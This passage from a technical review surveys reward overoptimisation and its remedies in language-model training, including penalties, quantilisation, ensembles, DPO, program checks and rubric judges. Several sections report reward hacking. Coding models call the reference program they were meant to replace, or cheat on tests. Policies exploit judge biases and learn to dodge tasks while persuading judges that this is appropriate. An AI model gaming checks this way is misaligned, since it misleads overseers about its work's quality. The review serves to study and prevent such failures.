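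Early stopping needs a measure of quality other than the score. Wahi points out that quality can start to fall before the score levels off, so a developer who waits for a plateau may stop too late. Stopping also ends training on every prompt at once, including those where answers were still improving.

### A penalty on large probability ratios

Under a KL penalty, an output's probability grows exponentially with its score. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this makes the penalty too weak, and propose one based on the chi-squared divergence:

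D = ½·E[(policy(y|x)/reference(y|x) − 1)²], averaged over the reference model's outputs

If this replaces the KL term in the objective, the ideal policy becomes

policy(y|x) = reference(y|x)·max(0, 1 + λ(U(x, y) − c))

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Probability now grows in a straight line with the score. If the scores span a range R, no output can become more than 1 + λR times as likely as before, whereas a KL penalty allows a factor of up to exp(λR). For λ = 5 and R = 1, the limits are 6 and 148.

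The chi-squared divergence also limits how much less accurate the reward model can be on the new policy's outputs. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score on the reference model's outputs. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the new policy's outputs is at most

ε·√(1 + 2D)

A small KL divergence gives no such guarantee, as the case of heavy-tailed scores showed.

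Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, uses both penalties. It makes one change to DPO, replacing the logarithm of each probability ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. The table applies the three options to two examples from earlier sections, with the same β for each penalty.

| | Reference model | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Both (as in χPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented citations, λ = 5 | 1% | 60% | 6% | 4% |
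| Answers that endorse a mistaken belief, λ = 10 | 30% | 98% | 100% | 82% |

The chi-squared penalty is very effective against the rare error but does almost nothing about the common one. If the rare answers were excellent instead of dishonest, but had the same scores, the penalty would still limit them to 6%.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. After one pass through the data at a standard β of 0.05, the win rates were nearly equal, at 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, they fell to 48.0% and 38.0%. With β reduced to 0.005, which weakens the penalty, and four passes, χPO won 51.6% of comparisons and DPO won 0.5%. χPO's penalty therefore made poorly chosen settings far less harmful but barely improved the best result. Developers also can't use the theory to choose β, because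 the ideal value depends on quantities they can't observe.

### Sampling from the top fraction

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits probability ratios directly. It ranks the reference model's outputs by score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from that group in proportion to the reference model's probabilities. Every output in the group becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other output gets probability zero. So for any measure of harm H that is never negative,

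expected harm = Σ policy(y|x)·H(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ reference(y|x)·H(y)

The sum on the right is the reference model's own expected harm. If one reference answer in a million is disastrous, sampling from the top 1% produces a disastrous answer at most once in 10,000. The bound doesn't require knowing what the disaster is or how the reward model scores it, and it holds even when errors are heavy-tailed, because the sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks answers.

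Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It can only return one of its n samples, so it makes no output more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as sampling from the top 1%.

If quality follows a bell curve and the score measures it perfectly, quantilisation to the top 1% improves on the reference model's average answer by 2.7 standard deviations on average, at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The exponential formula improves quality by 3.0 standard deviations at the same divergence. Quantilisation therefore improves quality slightly less, but it multiplies the probability of an answer scoring 5 standard deviations above average by only 100, compared with about 39,000 for the exponential formula.

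The right q depends on where the errors are. In Gans's three-answer example, sampling from the top half produces the good answer 96% of the time and the flawed one 4% of the time. Average quality is 0.88, slightly better than at the best λ. It falls to 0.80 for the top tenth and 0.40 for the top 2%, which contains only the flawed answer. In Wahi's example of a common worthless answer with the highest score, sampling from the top half would give only worthless answers. This is consistent with the bound, which limits the increase in harm to a doubling, so a harm that half the answers already cause could come from all of them.

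### Capping and reshaping the score

Developers can also change the score before training on it. Fu and colleagues found that a fixed ceiling on the reward had much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score with

σ(U(x, y) − U(x, y′))

where y′ is an answer from the reference model. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. It rises from 0.50 for equal scores to 0.98 for a lead of 4 points, and hardly any further after that. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to improve at first and almost none to pursue extreme scores.

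PAR limits large errors but not small ones. If padding raises an answer's score by 1 point, its reward still rises from 0.50 to 0.73. PAR also limits improvement when a very high score is deserved.

In the broadest of these head-to-head tests, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven alternatives. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass through the prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the results. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the model before reward training.

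| Method | What it changes | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | – | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Plain PPO | Nothing | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| PAR | Turns scores into preference probabilities | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| Minmax | Rescales scores by the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| LSC | Takes the logarithm of a preference probability | 47.6% | 4.82 |
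| Meanstd | Standardises scores by their running mean and spread | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clip | Clips scores to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| ODIN | Trains separate scores for length and quality, uses only quality | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| Reg | Regularises the reward model's training | 0.0% | 1.45 |

ODIN, which is meant to remove the reward for length, produced the longest answers. Clipping may have failed because its limits rose with the average score.

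The differences look enormous partly because every run used a KL weight of only 0.005 and the table reports the final policy, not the best one from each run. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on peak performance. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so the timing of early stopping matters less. They suggest stopping when the reshaped reward levels off. But PAR's reward levels off by design once the reward model strongly favours the new answers, whether or not people would, so developers still need an independent check of answer quality.

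Some of what PAR prevents may be unstable training rather than reward hacking. In further tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, plain PPO first raised the score while quality fell, and then the score collapsed too. A policy that was only exploiting the reward model would keep its high score. Fu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the network PPO uses to estimate expected scores, which learns poorly when rewards are very large. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no such network, and made little difference to a Qwen model that was already stable without it.

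Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of answers, each with one from a PAR-trained policy and one from its starting model. One researcher preferred the trained policy's answer in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano. This supports the judge's estimate of how much PAR helps, but the two researchers did not compare PAR with the other methods.

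### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2, because of a single outlier that may well be a mistake. Taking the lowest score instead gives 1 against 1.5. A third option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement:

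combined score = average − w·variance

The first answer's scores have a variance of 4, so with w = 0.5 its combined score is 0, and the second answer again ranks higher.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, an ensemble improved the final result of best-of-n by up to about 75% over a single proxy. With correct labels, the gain was about 30%. Quality never fell with the lowest score or the variance penalty, even at 12,500 samples per prompt, but the plain average did not prevent a decline when labels were wrong. Under PPO, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what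 a single reward model needed, prevented the decline with almost no loss of quality.

These conditions suit an ensemble because the wrong labels were random, so they did not push all five proxies towards the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* and got less encouraging results. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. These 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet on summaries and chat, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

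Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked best. In best-of-n on the Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models, the summaries they selected beat the starting model's in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have had the same errors. A second judge, PaLM 2, also rated ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more decline during reinforcement learning. The method of combining an ensemble's scores mattered little. Taking the average was usually best or close to it, and taking the lowest score did slightly worse overall.

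The ensembles failed wherever all their members made the same mistake. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chat answers in the training data were lists, but training against the ensemble raised the share to roughly 50%. Summaries of the Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy on news articles, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members' scores tend to differ on close calls, but may all extrapolate in the same direction on outputs far from their training data, where differences would be most useful.

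Five reward models also take more memory and computation than one, and ensembles that need less of either tend to have more similar members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives a single shared network several output layers and uses the lowest of their scores. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), other researchers found that ensembles with separate sets of small added weights resist reward hacking better than ensembles that vary only the output layer. Since Llama- and Gemma-based reward models inherit different values from pretraining, mixing model families should also help, though probably not with a bias towards length or lists that most reward models share.

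### Training on adversarial outputs

Disagreement between reward models is better for finding terrible outputs than for ranking ordinary ones. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between disagreement and quality, as scored by a gold reward model. It was −0.70 on answers written to provoke disagreement but only −0.05 on ordinary answers, where a variance penalty would therefore mostly add noise.

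Their method searches for such answers. They train a separate policy to produce answers that the target reward model scores above the average for the reference model's answers but a second reward model scores very low. They keep the most extreme cases, pair each with an ordinary good answer, and label the ordinary answer as preferred. They then add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search stopped working.

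The attacks succeeded against well-known public reward models. The table shows how often four human annotators, who didn't know the source of each answer, rejected an answer that the reward model had scored higher.

| Target reward model | Adversarial policy | Policy trained too long on the score | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
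| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of long answers |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Answers without punctuation |

Policies later trained with the retrained reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Training was also more stable than with two kinds of ensemble, or with a simpler method that adds comparisons against random answers to other prompts. Language models and a reward model, not people, judged these policies. Peak quality rose only slightly, and the reward model's RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

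Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse, probably because the adversarial answers were too alike. The automatic labelling also treats strange answers as bad, so the reward model could learn to penalise good but unusual answers. Bukharin and colleagues note that the search misses any flaw that all the reward models share. It would not find the habit of answering in lists, which Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles failed to prevent.

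### New labels during training

Asking people to compare the current policy's outputs can correct errors that every reward model shares. In the invented-citation example, training at λ = 5 raises the share of random pairs that contain one honest answer and one with an invented citation from 2% to 48%. These pairs are then common enough that even a small new batch of comparisons would reveal that people dislike invented citations, and the reward model can be retrained on that batch.

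Collecting new labels takes human time and repeated retraining. The model also still gets somewhat worse in each round before the new labels arrive, so developers still need to restrain optimisation between rounds. A fixed public reward model, like the one behind *Rufus-Air*, avoids the extra labelling but gets none of these corrections.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a reward model up to date without new human labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy network computes as it processes an answer. At every training step, R2M treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and uses these pairs to update a small part of the reward model. A second term in the loss spreads the scores further apart.

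With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained by GRPO, R2M raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 29.5% to 35.6%. Updating only the reward model's output layer, without using the hidden states, raised it to 32.0%. On the Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.2% to 81.0%, while updating the output layer alone lowered it to 67.0%. The hidden states evidently mattered, because replacing them with random noise in a similar experiment removed the gain.

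These results show that R2M produces a better policy by the end of training, but not that it resists overoptimisation. Ordinary GRPO improved the model too, so there was no collapse to prevent, and the AlpacaEval results again came from an automatic judge. R2M is also trained on its own scores, so if it scores a padded answer highest, the next update treats that answer as the preferred one. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, but those comparisons did not include the trained policy's own outputs, where an error shared by the policy and the reward model would cause harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots instead of removing them.

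### Mistaken raters and conflicting values

Ensembles, adversarial training and R2M all address reward models that mispredict people's judgments, but they offer little protection when the judgments themselves are wrong. If raters choose flattering answers, every member of an ensemble learns to reward flattery, and an adversarial search finds no disagreement to exploit. Collecting new labels can make the problem worse. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training made wrong answers more convincing, so each new batch of labels from the same evaluators would contain more errors than the last. Correcting this requires better-informed raters or a separate signal, such as the penalty on agreement with false beliefs.

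An ordinary ensemble also fails to detect conflicts between raters. Five reward models trained on the Pell Grant votes would all learn that 80% of users prefer the shorter answer. They would agree more closely as the data grew, because their disagreement reflects a shortage of evidence rather than a division among users. An ensemble could reveal the division if each model were trained on a different group of raters, but developers would first have to know which groups to separate.

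Restraints on the optimiser help here because they don't require anyone to identify the error. Suppose the reference model mentions the grant in half its answers. At λ = 10, training on the ordinary score would reduce this to about one answer in a million. PAR shrinks the score gap between the two answers from 1.39 to 0.3, which leaves the grant in about one answer in 21. However, PAR would also preserve a false answer to the same extent if 80% of users had rightly rejected it.

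## What can replace a learned reward model?

The remedies so far keep the reward model and limit the damage from its errors. Developers can instead replace it by training directly on comparisons, checking answers with a program, having a language model grade answers against written criteria, or predicting which of two answers people would choose without scoring either one. All of these methods still train the policy on a proxy for true quality, so a replacement should be judged by whether it removes a source of error or only moves it elsewhere.

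### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) took the formula for the ideal policy, solved it for the score, and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry loss to get the loss given earlier. Training with this loss needs no sampling or reinforcement learning. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Later comparisons have been less favourable to DPO. In one included in the review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

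DPO still has an implied reward, equal to β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form can express every Bradley-Terry reward, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Lamparth and colleagues show that a DPO policy is the exact optimum of its own implied reward under a KL penalty, so DPO in effect fits a reward model and fully optimises it in a single step.

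Flaws in the comparisons therefore have the same effect as before. Suppose again that raters choose an answer endorsing a mistaken belief 62% of the time, and the reference model endorses it in 30% of its answers. DPO's loss is lowest when β times the change in log-odds equals log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. With β = 0.1, the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of about 134, and the policy endorses the belief 98% of the time, as it would after ideal training against a reward model.

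### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO also suffers the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, even though it never queries a reward model on new outputs. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. For each they tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the results with the human summaries.

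With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When β was small, so that the policy could move far, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model's win rate declined almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, perhaps because IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two answers, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

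Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in d, which they had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall in win rates more strongly than any exact formula. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, so it only loosely constrains the probabilities the policy gives to other answers. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. The loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally likely, even if the policy gives C nearly all the time. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, while the probability of both compared sequences fell. An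 ordinary reward model might also misjudge C, but the KL penalty in reinforcement learning would apply to C directly.

Developers also get little warning, because for models of a given size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward on held-out comparisons had a visible relationship with the win rate.

More recent theory focuses on the missing coverage. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the guarantees for standard DPO require data that cover what any possible policy might write. The paper's pessimistic variant needs coverage only of the policy one hopes to match, although the proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output. The χPO penalty serves the same purpose. The more practical remedy is to compare the policy's own new answers, but those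 comparisons need labels, and in most of the experiments described earlier a reward model supplied them.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check an answer by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses the result of this check as the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method's best-known early success, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained this model with two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for formatting the reasoning and answer correctly. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

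The company says it kept neural reward models out of this training because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra computation and complicates the process. The training settings would have made hacking a serious risk. Training ran for 10,400 steps with a KL weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps the current policy became the new reference model. At the optimum for that weight, an error of 0.01 in a score would multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000.

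The rules rewarded only correctness and format. R1-Zero solved 95.9% of the problems in MATH-500, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

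DeepSeek also brought reward models back for general requests. Its helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged. The developers matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset to reduce length bias. Even so, the reward rose during training while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

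That final stage raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 62.1% to 87.6% and the score on Arena-Hard, another test with a language-model judge, from 75.6% to 92.3%. The Arena-Hard gain may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using that benchmark's prompt format. Human votes are better evidence, and they put R1 in a tie for first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, after an adjustment for style. A short period of preference training seems to have helped with tasks the rules could not score, but DeepSeek still lists writing among the tasks it has no dependable reward for.

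### How policies game a checker

A program that checks a model's output can't misjudge people's preferences as a learned reward model can, but it checks only what its author thought to test. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. Early versions of the model often wrote programs that called the slower reference program they were supposed to replace, for example by falling back on it after an error. These programs earned a reward because their results were correct.

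GRPO makes such tricks spread quickly on hard problems. If one attempt in a group of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, its adjusted score is 3.9. If half the attempts succeed, each successful one scores only 1. When the model cannot yet solve a problem without the trick, an attempt that uses it may be the only one rewarded, so it gets the strongest reinforcement. The developers switched to a more capable starting model and gave zero reward to answers that used the reference library's functions. They added the second rule because the stronger model had rewritten only the trivial operations and left the computationally heavy ones unchanged.

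In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained policies against seven degraded versions of an exact checker. They also scored every attempt with the exact checker to measure the gap between the two scores. One degraded version was too generous, and the policy learned to pad its work. The score from that version ended at 0.940, while the exact score on 96 held-out episodes fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another version checked only outcomes, and its score reached the maximum and then gave no further training signal. An audit of each checker, together with a short pilot run, predicted which failure would occur.

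*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that had learned to cheat in one programming environment also cheated on two standard sets of coding problems, though less often on the harder set. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, cheating was far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. There were only nine ambiguous problems, but the result makes sense because an agent can still see what the tests require when the task is unclear.

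Program checks come closest to removing the proxy when the developer wants exactly what the program tests, such as a correct final number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that these checks don't test how the model reached its answer, so a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning get the same reward. Programs also can't check whether a condolence letter is tactful or whether someone should leave a job.

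### Written principles and rubrics

Language models can grade such answers if someone writes down what to look for. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* traces the approach to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic used one fixed set of principles for all tasks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) and similar work instead write a separate list of weighted criteria, a rubric, for each prompt. A grader, which is another language model, decides whether each criterion applies, and the reward is

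(weight of desired criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

A rubric for a question about a child's fever might give 5 points for advising urgent care if the child is hard to wake, 3 for asking the child's age and 2 for not recommending aspirin. An answer that fails only to ask the age gets 7 of 10 points, or 0.7. Unlike a reward model's score, this score comes with reasons that a doctor can correct. But the policy can exploit both the grader's mistakes and the rubric's omissions.

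*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the two. In it, researchers at Scale AI trained policies with a weak or a strong grader and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. The last two columns show how many criteria the grader newly credited during training but the panel unanimously rejected.

| Grader | Agreement with panel | Rejected, medicine | Rejected, science |
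|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–83% | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The grader typically erred by giving credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors, and the mix of error types was nearly the same.

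A stronger grader did not make up for the rubric's flaws. On medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the policy trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and less than 9% was for avoiding faults, because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could mislead. The policies therefore wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

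*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that such training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two positions may be compatible, because random and systematic errors affect training differently. If a grader reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, an answer gets credit 80% of the time for a criterion it meets and 20% of the time for one it fails, so the policy still has an incentive to meet the criterion, though a weaker one. If the grader always gives full credit to answers that meet one part of a two-part criterion, the policy has no incentive to meet the other part. The paper also evaluates policies with a stronger grader, but that grader still scores rubric criteria, so the evaluation may not reveal what the rubric leaves out.

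### Biased judges and persuasive policies

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in a language-model judge to see how a policy finds them. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a set format, a blessing, or self-praise. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and on following instructions. In six of the eight combinations of feature and task, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

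On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Policies began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to occur in good answers. In the instruction-following runs, they began exploiting the favoured words around step 116, and self-praise, which mostly occurred in worse answers, around step 478. This pattern rests on only six cases, but it fits the history of length bias, where longer answers did tend to be better.

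Letting the judge reason before it gives a score might make it harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this using gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, some to reason first and some to score at once, then trained policies against each kind. Policies trained with the direct judges soon showed the familiar pattern of a rising proxy score and a falling gold score. Policies trained with the reasoning judges got very high gold scores, even though the two kinds of judge had agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on fixed examples.

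When the researchers read the answers, they found that the successful policies had learned a formula for avoiding the task and persuading the judge that this was appropriate. The formula also worked on a judge not used in training. On creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The judges' instructions already included a rule against answers designed to win high scores. Training with better judges had thus led the policy to exploit a flaw that those judges shared with the gold judge, so a rising gold score is weak evidence of quality unless people also read the outputs.

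Other defences change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows that a rubric which a language model writes directly from the prompt can give full marks to a poor answer. Its method generates answers that exploit the rubric and uses them to improve it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step and scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. Removing 30% to 50% worked best, and a stronger judge then rated the policy higher on unfamiliar benchmarks. If the criteria are weighted equally, though, dropout doesn't change an answer's average reward, so it can make an exploit harder to learn, but the exploit still raises the average reward.

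A written standard also lets its author choose the values, and the author can write the raters' bias into it, as happened with the rubric for social harmony.

### Preferences without a single scale

A reward model puts all answers to a prompt on one scale, so it can't represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that real preferences may be circular. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) proposes replacing the score with a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts how often people would choose the first. The goal of training is then a policy that no other policy beats on average. This policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the rater's choice, so if both players use it, neither gains by switching. *Structure from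 Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that adding a KL penalty guarantees that the game has only one equilibrium.

Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each answer wins half its comparisons, so Bradley-Terry fitting gives all three the same score, and training leaves the reference model unchanged. If that model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a policy that always answers C would beat it 62% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time, and no policy beats it more than half the time. Its answers are also more varied, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) cites this variety as one of the original arguments for the method.

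The preference model is still a network fitted to comparisons. If it wrongly predicts that padded answers beat all others, the equilibrium without a KL penalty consists of padded answers. Nash learning doesn't assume that preferences fit a single scale, but it inherits the raters' mistakes, and the majority can still outvote a minority, as in the Pell Grant example.

### Matching the method to the task

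| Method | Where it fits best | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | General style and helpfulness, when the comparisons resemble the answers the policy will give | Raters' mistakes, the pull towards the majority, and poor control over answers outside the data |
| Program checks | Maths with known answers, code with thorough tests, exact formats | Everything the test omits, including sound reasoning and readability |
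| Rubrics with a model judge | Expert questions where specialists can list both requirements and faults | The judge's errors, missing criteria and the rubric author's values |
| Nash learning | Requests where preferences conflict and a mixture of answers is acceptable | Prediction errors, raters' mistakes and outvoted minorities |

Many requests combine these kinds of task. In a medical answer, a program can check a dose calculation and a rubric can list the warning signs, but it is harder to write down criteria for whether the answer would reassure a frightened patient without misleading them. Developers still depend on someone's judgment of whole answers for that part, and to train on that judgment at scale, they need a model that predicts it.
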